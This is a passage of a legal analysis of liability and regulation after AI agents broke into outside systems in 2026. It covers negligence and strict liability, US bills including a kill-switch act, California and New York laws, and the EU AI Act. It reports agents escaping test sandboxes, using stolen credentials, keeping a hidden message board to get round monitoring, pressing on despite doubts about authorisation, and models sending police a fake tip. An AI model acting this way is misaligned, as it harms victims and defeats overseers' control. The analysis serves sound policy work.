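Suppose a developer in California sells an AI agent with a setting that makes it ask a human for approval before using any password it finds. The developer has tested the agent thoroughly and warns in the instructions that the agent may enter closed systems if the setting is off. An estate agency turns it off to save time. During the next week, the agency ignores two alerts that the agent has tried passwords on other companies' websites.

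The agency then asks the agent to use public listings to find out how many offices in a building are empty. The agent finds the default password for the building's control system, logs in to look at the occupancy data and accidentally restarts the system. The lights go out on a staircase. Rosa, a visitor, falls and breaks her wrist, which costs her $40,000 in medical bills and lost wages. A café in the building has to close for the afternoon and loses $2,000 in sales.

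Rosa has a good negligence claim against the estate agency. The alerts warned it that the agent might break into something, and approving each login would have taken little effort. The agency would argue that a broken wrist was too remote a result of a search for empty offices. The success of that argument would depend on how generally the court described the risk. Interfering with a building's controls can obviously hurt people, but the agency had only seen its agent try passwords on websites. AB 316 would stop the agency from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously.

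The building's owner was careless too, because it never changed the default password. If a jury put 75% of the blame on the agency and 25% on the owner, their shares would be $30,000 and $10,000. California lets an injured person collect all of her medical bills and lost earnings from any party at fault, so Rosa could still get her $40,000 from the owner if the agency went bankrupt.

She would probably lose a negligence claim against the developer. She could try product liability, arguing that customers should not be able to turn the approval setting off. A court would have to accept that the agent is a product and then weigh the risks of letting customers turn the setting off against the benefits. Lior told Axios that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies deploying their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.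 Here the agency's choices as deployer caused most of the harm. The developer's contract might also require the agency to reimburse it for any claims, though Vorys questions whether such standard clauses adequately cover what an autonomous agent does.

If the accident happened in France with an agent sold after 9 December 2026, Rosa could sue the developer without proving that it was careless or arguing about whether software is a product. She would still need to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The developer's warning would help its defence, but might not be enough if the developer could foresee that busy customers would turn the setting off.

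The café would probably get nothing from anyone in California, because it suffered only a financial loss.

### When nobody was careless

Rosa's claim against the estate agency depends on the setting and the ignored alerts. If the agency had left the setting on and seen no sign of trouble, but the AI agent had still found an unexpected way into the building's system, Rosa would struggle to prove that the agency was negligent. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this is a serious weakness of negligence law. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still cause great harm, and the victims get nothing.

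Learned Hand's formula shows how this happens. The developer that spent $200,000 on isolation reduced the chance of a $5 million break-in to 1%. Suppose another $100,000 would reduce it to 0.1%. That would prevent only $45,000 of expected harm, so the developer can reasonably decline to spend the money. If the break-in then happens, the victim bears the $5 million loss. A developer that runs 100 such tests should expect about one break-in. But courts usually ask whether it took enough care over each test, and seldom consider whether it should have run so many.

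Weil would make developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. The developer would then have to consider an expected $50,000 in compensation for each test when deciding whether to run it at all. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages in some smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because no court could collect compensation after a disaster that ruined the company or destroyed the courts.

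Others have reached similar conclusions since the break-ins. Porcaro (2026) argues for the same category in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

On the other side, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for the most advanced AI, calling it the common law's "most general and flexible cause of action". This flexibility helps while the technology changes quickly, since a precaution that was optional last year can become part of reasonable care this year. Strict liability could also make a developer pay for accidents that a customer could have prevented much more easily, as the estate agency could have done by leaving one setting on.

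Weil's argument is strongest for agents that a developer runs itself, as OpenAI did in 2026. No customer could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI alone decided how many tests to run and how to contain them. But courts have normally confined strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to physical harm. Unless courts extended that liability or a legislature intervened, a victim that had lost only money, staff time or control of its files would still bear the cost.

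## What would new laws on AI agents add?

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration held that new laws on AI agents would add very little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on whether "the creators are liable for what they build" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

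This position has merit because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and it knows its own systems better than legislators do. Courts can also adapt old principles as the technology changes. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But Ohm supports only part of the administration's case. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he warned that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

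An older worry is that statutes about a particular technology go out of date quickly. In 1986 Congress let officials obtain emails more than 180 days old without a search warrant. Storage was expensive then, so it seemed reasonable to treat a message left on a server for six months as abandoned. Within twenty years people were keeping all their email on servers. The EU's AI Act was nearly out of date before it passed, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared.

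This worry is strongest for rules that describe a technique. It applies less to a duty to tell people that your software has broken into their computers, which would have made sense when the Morris worm spread in 1988 and will probably still make sense after people stop using the word "agent".

The main reply to Bessent is that courts normally act only after harm. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand, but only if the company expects its victims to find out and sue. Services Australia did not learn for almost twelve weeks that an agent had been in its server, and Hugging Face has not sued. Liability may also give a company a reason to disclose less about what its agents did.

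The White House seems to have noticed this problem. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. Stanciuc links the warning to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. The threat of lawsuits is evidently not enough to make companies report incidents if the government has to tell them to.

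### Bills that would make someone liable

On 1 October 2026, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarises its main terms. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

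The bill addresses the main gap in hacking law, which is that the present CFAA requires someone to have intended the access. A company can therefore be reckless about damage and still commit no offence. The developer's part of the bill would not require any intent. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since ExploitGym existed to measure how well they hack. A case over the attack on Hugging Face would therefore depend on whether the company's precautions were reasonable, as a negligence case would.

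Amending the CFAA could also help victims recover their costs. Negligence law rarely compensates a victim that has lost only staff time, but the CFAA defines "loss" to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. If the bill keeps that definition, a victim like Services Australia could have a claim for the cost of that time.

The weak point is the criminal penalty for developers. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which is a severe punishment for failing to know something they should have known. Congress could require recklessness for a conviction and keep the lower standard for civil claims. Prosecutors could not apply the new offence to the 2026 break-ins, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

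Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had. Roll Call called the bill "upcoming" the same day, and Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that the senators had announced it.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has gone further with the CLAIM Act. On 7 October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that this draft legislation would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer that spent $200,000 isolating a test and still caused a $5 million break-in would have to pay, which neither negligence law nor the Hawley–Murphy bill would require.

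*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) objects that strict liability could deter companies from using agents at all unless they have a practical way to manage and insure against the risk. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a shop that rents an agent it does not understand, but much less so for a developer running its own tests.

An earlier bill on product liability, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the office of Sen. Josh Hawley. That would settle a question that American courts have so far addressed case by case, but it would do little for people harmed by a model that its developer never released.

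### Registers, inventories and logs

Other proposals would make agents easier to trace. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to write standards for organisations that use agents. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) explains that the standards would cover how to:

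- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on a network;
- verify who built and who operates each one;
- detect agents that go beyond their approved limits;
- withdraw an agent's access at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

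These standards would mainly help organisations see agents inside their own networks. A bank could use them to find agents that staff had installed without permission, for example. But the agent in the Medicare case came from outside, so an inventory at Services Australia would not have included it. OpenAI knew which models it was running, but nobody noticed in time what they were doing. Real-time monitoring might have helped, if OpenAI had adopted the standard and acted on the alarms.

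Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, now numbered S. 5051, would create a public register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list as a way to establish human ownership. The bill is also about competition. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* says it would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms and require them to show other websites valid authorisation. Amazon wanted to be able to block Perplexity's shopping agent, but under this bill it might have to let a registered agent in. The bill is about agents that serve consumers, so neither of OpenAI's break-ins would fall within its main purpose.

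Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious register. The owner would register each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms would set out what the agent may do, and software would check the agent's actions against those terms as the agent worked. The owner or another authority could revoke the agent's permission. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has a valid login, but not who is legally responsible for it.

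The need for a rule like this is clearest where a few people run many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts run by only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety agents each. A victim that traced an attack to one of those accounts would still need to find the person who runs it.

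Moltbook also illustrates the main weakness of registration. A badly configured database exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses to prove its identity. Anyone who stole one could perhaps have posed as somebody else's agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used stolen credentials, and an agent willing to do that may not present its own registration. Similarly, car number plates are very useful for tracing careless drivers but much less useful when the car is stolen.

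Logs would be more useful than a register in the two main cases. Nobody now doubts that OpenAI ran the agents. Hugging Face and Services Australia needed to learn quickly what the agents had taken, which OpenAI's records showed. A law could require developers to keep complete logs for a fixed period and give victims the parts about their own systems. Investigators could also use such logs when they suspected a state, though the logs of a government's own agents would presumably be on secret servers.

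### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to make sure companies can switch off advanced AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions annually, which partly answers the worry that statutes become outdated.

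A company would need the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. It would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, from slowing the system to shutting it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

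The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but their bill might not cover it. Only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" count as covered incidents. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. ExploitGym was a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the whole attack took place during one. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would still have a reasonable argument.

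The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Without it, a company would have to report every time a model tried to escape from a test designed to see whether it would. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters were presumably thinking of tests that stayed contained. Congress could solve the problem by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

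Another difficulty is that the bill's definition of losing control may not cover the Medicare intrusion. The definition requires a system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, but the agent was pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, by a method nobody wanted. The definition does include behaviour contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", and a government health portal might qualify, but a bill about agents ought to cover unwanted methods more plainly.

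An off switch also probably would not have prevented either break-in. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but didn't, because the people who could have given the order did not understand what was happening. A company has to notice a problem before it can use an off switch, so requiring one would help much less without good monitoring.

The bill would also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A developer can shut down only the copies on its own servers. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, warns of agents that could escape their operators' control entirely. Shutting down such agents would require finding the computers they run on and persuading or ordering the owners to act.

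Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By early December, Congress had not passed any of the bills described here. Any it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Two other bills, both mentioned in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, are in the same position: Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from late June, and the FRONTIER AI Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte.

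### State laws on frontier AI

California already had a law on advanced AI when the agents broke in. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Most AI rules apply only once a company releases a product, so this requirement is unusually relevant to OpenAI's tests.

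But SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also lets each company write its own framework, and does not specify how to isolate a test or when to stop one.

The duty to report is narrow for the same reason. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither of the 2026 break-ins is known to have caused either. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California could argue that the agents' hidden message board met that test. It would be very hard to argue that the Medicare agent did, because it got past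 a website's defences and is not known to have deceived OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that the state had opened registration for these developers and that fines would reach $1 million for a first violation. Lawmakers based the final version largely on California's law, so the shorter deadline would not necessarily bring in more incident reports.

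### The EU's AI Act and its research exemption

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers think the law does not cover such tests because of an exemption for research. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

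The lawyers have a serious point, because the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The act does cover testing "in real world conditions", but it defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data. That sounds like something a company plans, whereas OpenAI's agents got out by themselves.

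The Commission can point out that the act's list of duties includes reducing risks that stem from a model's development. Legislators are unlikely to have mentioned development if they meant to ignore everything before release. The Commission could also focus on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack. If that model was already on the European market, the exemption would be much harder to use. The dispute could go either way, and the outcome matters well beyond these two companies because a developer's most capable and least predictable models are usually the ones it has not yet released.

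Even if the Commission wins, the act is a poor fit for the Medicare case. It addresses risks to the European Union, and the victim was Australian. The incident would probably not count as serious either, since serious incidents under the act involve effects such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The German website that OpenAI's agents took over has a clearer connection to Europe, but the harm may not have been serious enough.

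### Would anyone have known sooner?

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. The table shows when each law would have required a report if it had applied from that date.

| Law or bill | Who receives the report | Latest date | Would the intrusion have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
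| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York State | 15 August | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | No fixed date in the act | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act, not passed | US Department of Homeland Security | 27 August | Doubtful |

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia on 10 September, so even a report made at the 15-day deadline would have come two weeks earlier. But none of these reports would have gone to Services Australia. The Kill Switch bill would also exempt non-public information in the reports from freedom of information laws. That may encourage companies to be frank with officials, but it would not help an organisation that doesn't know it is a victim.

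A report to Washington could still have helped Australia indirectly, because a state's duty of due diligence usually depends on what it knows, and a domestic reporting law can inform it. American officials might therefore be careful about what they ask companies to report, though refusing to learn of a danger would be hard to defend in public.

The simplest improvement would be a duty to notify the hacked computer's owner directly. Under a 72-hour deadline, Services Australia would have been notified by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was. The Australian government's plan to make AI companies report hacks could create this duty if reports must go to the victim as well as a regulator, and to a monitored address.

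A deadline of this kind would have changed almost nothing in the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face found the intruders itself and OpenAI went public the day after its staff made the connection. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent escaped, whether or not it had harmed anyone, would have mattered far more. Under such a rule, similar to the reporting of near misses by airlines, OpenAI might have had to file a report after an agent reached the internet on 26 May, weeks before either break-in.

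Such a rule still depends on staff understanding what they have seen, and in May OpenAI's staff apparently did not. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that Congress should require companies to have embedded evaluators while they develop models and use them internally. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning. An outside evaluator reading the agents' messages in late May would have had a reasonable chance of recognising the danger and no commercial reason to keep the tests running. Of the proposals made to Congress that autumn, embedding evaluators seems the most likely to have prevented both break-ins.

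### Rules for what agents do after approval

Csernatoni and Pawlak think Europe's problem is how poorly its rules fit agents, rather than how many rules it has. In their view, the EU designed its framework for "human operators and static software". The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and states may build some of the most dangerous agents for those purposes. The EU's cybersecurity certificates suit a product that behaves the same way every time, but an agent can pass an assessment and later behave differently because someone gave it a new tool or it read a hostile web page.

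Supporters of new laws want to regulate what an agent does while it is running. Organisations would have to limit what it can reach, log its actions, watch for changes in its behaviour and be able to suspend it. Supporters also want more duties for deployers, the organisations that put agents to work. One of their examples is Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which for weeks summarised confidential emails that customers had marked as off limits. A coding error caused this, and no attacker was involved.

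Most of this advice would suit the estate agency that turned off its agent's approval setting, but it needs some adjustment for the break-ins of 2026. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe puts too much weight on developers and too little on deployers, but in the break-ins OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and no customer was involved. A developer running its own agents should therefore have at least the duties of a deployer, including during tests.

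Logs and limits constrain an agent from outside, but developers could also design the agent itself to refuse illegal actions, even when its user asks for them. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should do this, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would have to comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers no longer need to pick a few rules and translate them into computer code, as earlier writers imagined, because language models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language.

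They would also place legal duties directly on agents. This would be a large change, since the Ninth Circuit has just described an AI assistant as a tool and not a person. They compare the change with earlier ones, such as the legal personality of companies, and it would not require giving agents rights. Courts could then call an agent's act illegal even if no human had a guilty mind. Someone would still have to answer for the act, so a legislature would need to decide when the developer or user pays.

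The Medicare case supports the idea, because an agent that stopped when the website refused its request would have done no harm and could have told OpenAI that the figures were not public. The Hugging Face case is more discouraging, because at least one agent there recognised that it might lack authorisation and carried on. A developer would have to train agents to act on such doubts, and a regulator would want tests showing that they do.

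Even a reliably law-abiding agent can be wrong about the facts, as Anthropic's models may have been when the company told them they had no internet access. Deciding how cautious an agent should be would also be hard. Websites block automated visitors for many reasons, and reading a public page against the owner's wishes is not always illegal. If agents stopped at every obstacle, they would be much less useful. A rule limited to passwords, access controls and software flaws would preserve most of that usefulness.

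### Agreements between states

None of these laws would bind a foreign government's agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to argue for international red lines against autonomous cyber operations that target civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals or systems such as nuclear command and control. They say a high-risk deployment should, at a minimum, require political approval and a documented risk assessment.

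A red line that lists forbidden targets could go further than the UN's voluntary norm on critical infrastructure, which covers only operations that already violate a state's obligations. If states agreed never to send an autonomous agent into a hospital's network, they would not need to argue afterwards about whether the damage met a disputed legal threshold.

The United States and China could start by agreeing to ban AI agents from attacking each other's infrastructure without human approval. They have made one similar statement, in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

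Such a promise would be very hard to check. Engineers at a damaged power station can't tell from the damage whether an officer approved the attack, and the attacker's logs would be secret. A ban on autonomous attacks might also imply that attacks ordered by a person are more acceptable, though they would harm a hospital's patients just as much. A clearer rule would protect hospitals from every kind of cyber operation and treat the use of an unsupervised agent as a reason for a stronger response.

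A ban on states' own attacks would also fail to cover private companies' tests, which caused all the trouble in 2026. To address those, governments would have to promise to supervise developers and warn foreign victims. The prospects for such commitments are poor for now. Russia's proposals for a cyber treaty have made little progress since 2011, and Axios reports that in September American officials were pressing other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. A short agreement on whom to call after a break-in would be easier to reach than a treaty on liability, and it would have been more useful in the Medicare case than a red line.

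### Matching the gaps to remedies

Some gaps need only a settled interpretation of an existing rule. Others need an amended rule, a new duty, or better evidence for applying rules that are already adequate.

| Gap in existing law | Remedy | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| A government denies that old rules cover agents | Interpretation | Treating general rules as covering agents unless states have made an exception |
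| A state says its own agent went beyond its orders | Interpretation | Looking at the officials' decision to run the agent |
| States disagree about how serious an intrusion must be | Interpretation | Governments naming the rule they think another state has broken |
| A victim cannot prove who ran an agent or what it took | Better evidence | Complete logs, with access for victims and investigators |
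| Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer was careless | Better evidence | Independent evaluators inside companies, and court orders for records |
| No one intended the break-in, so no one committed a hacking offence | Amendment | Making recklessness about the access itself enough for a conviction |
| A victim has lost only money or staff time | Amendment | Letting victims recover the reasonable cost of responding |
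| A developer took reasonable care and its agent still caused harm | Amendment | Strict liability, at least for a developer's own tests |
| AI laws exempt tests that escape | Amendment | Ending the exemption once an agent reaches an outside computer |
| A company knows about an intrusion and the victim does not | New duty | Notifying the victim within days, and reporting escapes that cause no harm |
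| A state does not supervise developers whose agents break in abroad | New duty | An agreement to supervise tests and pass on warnings |
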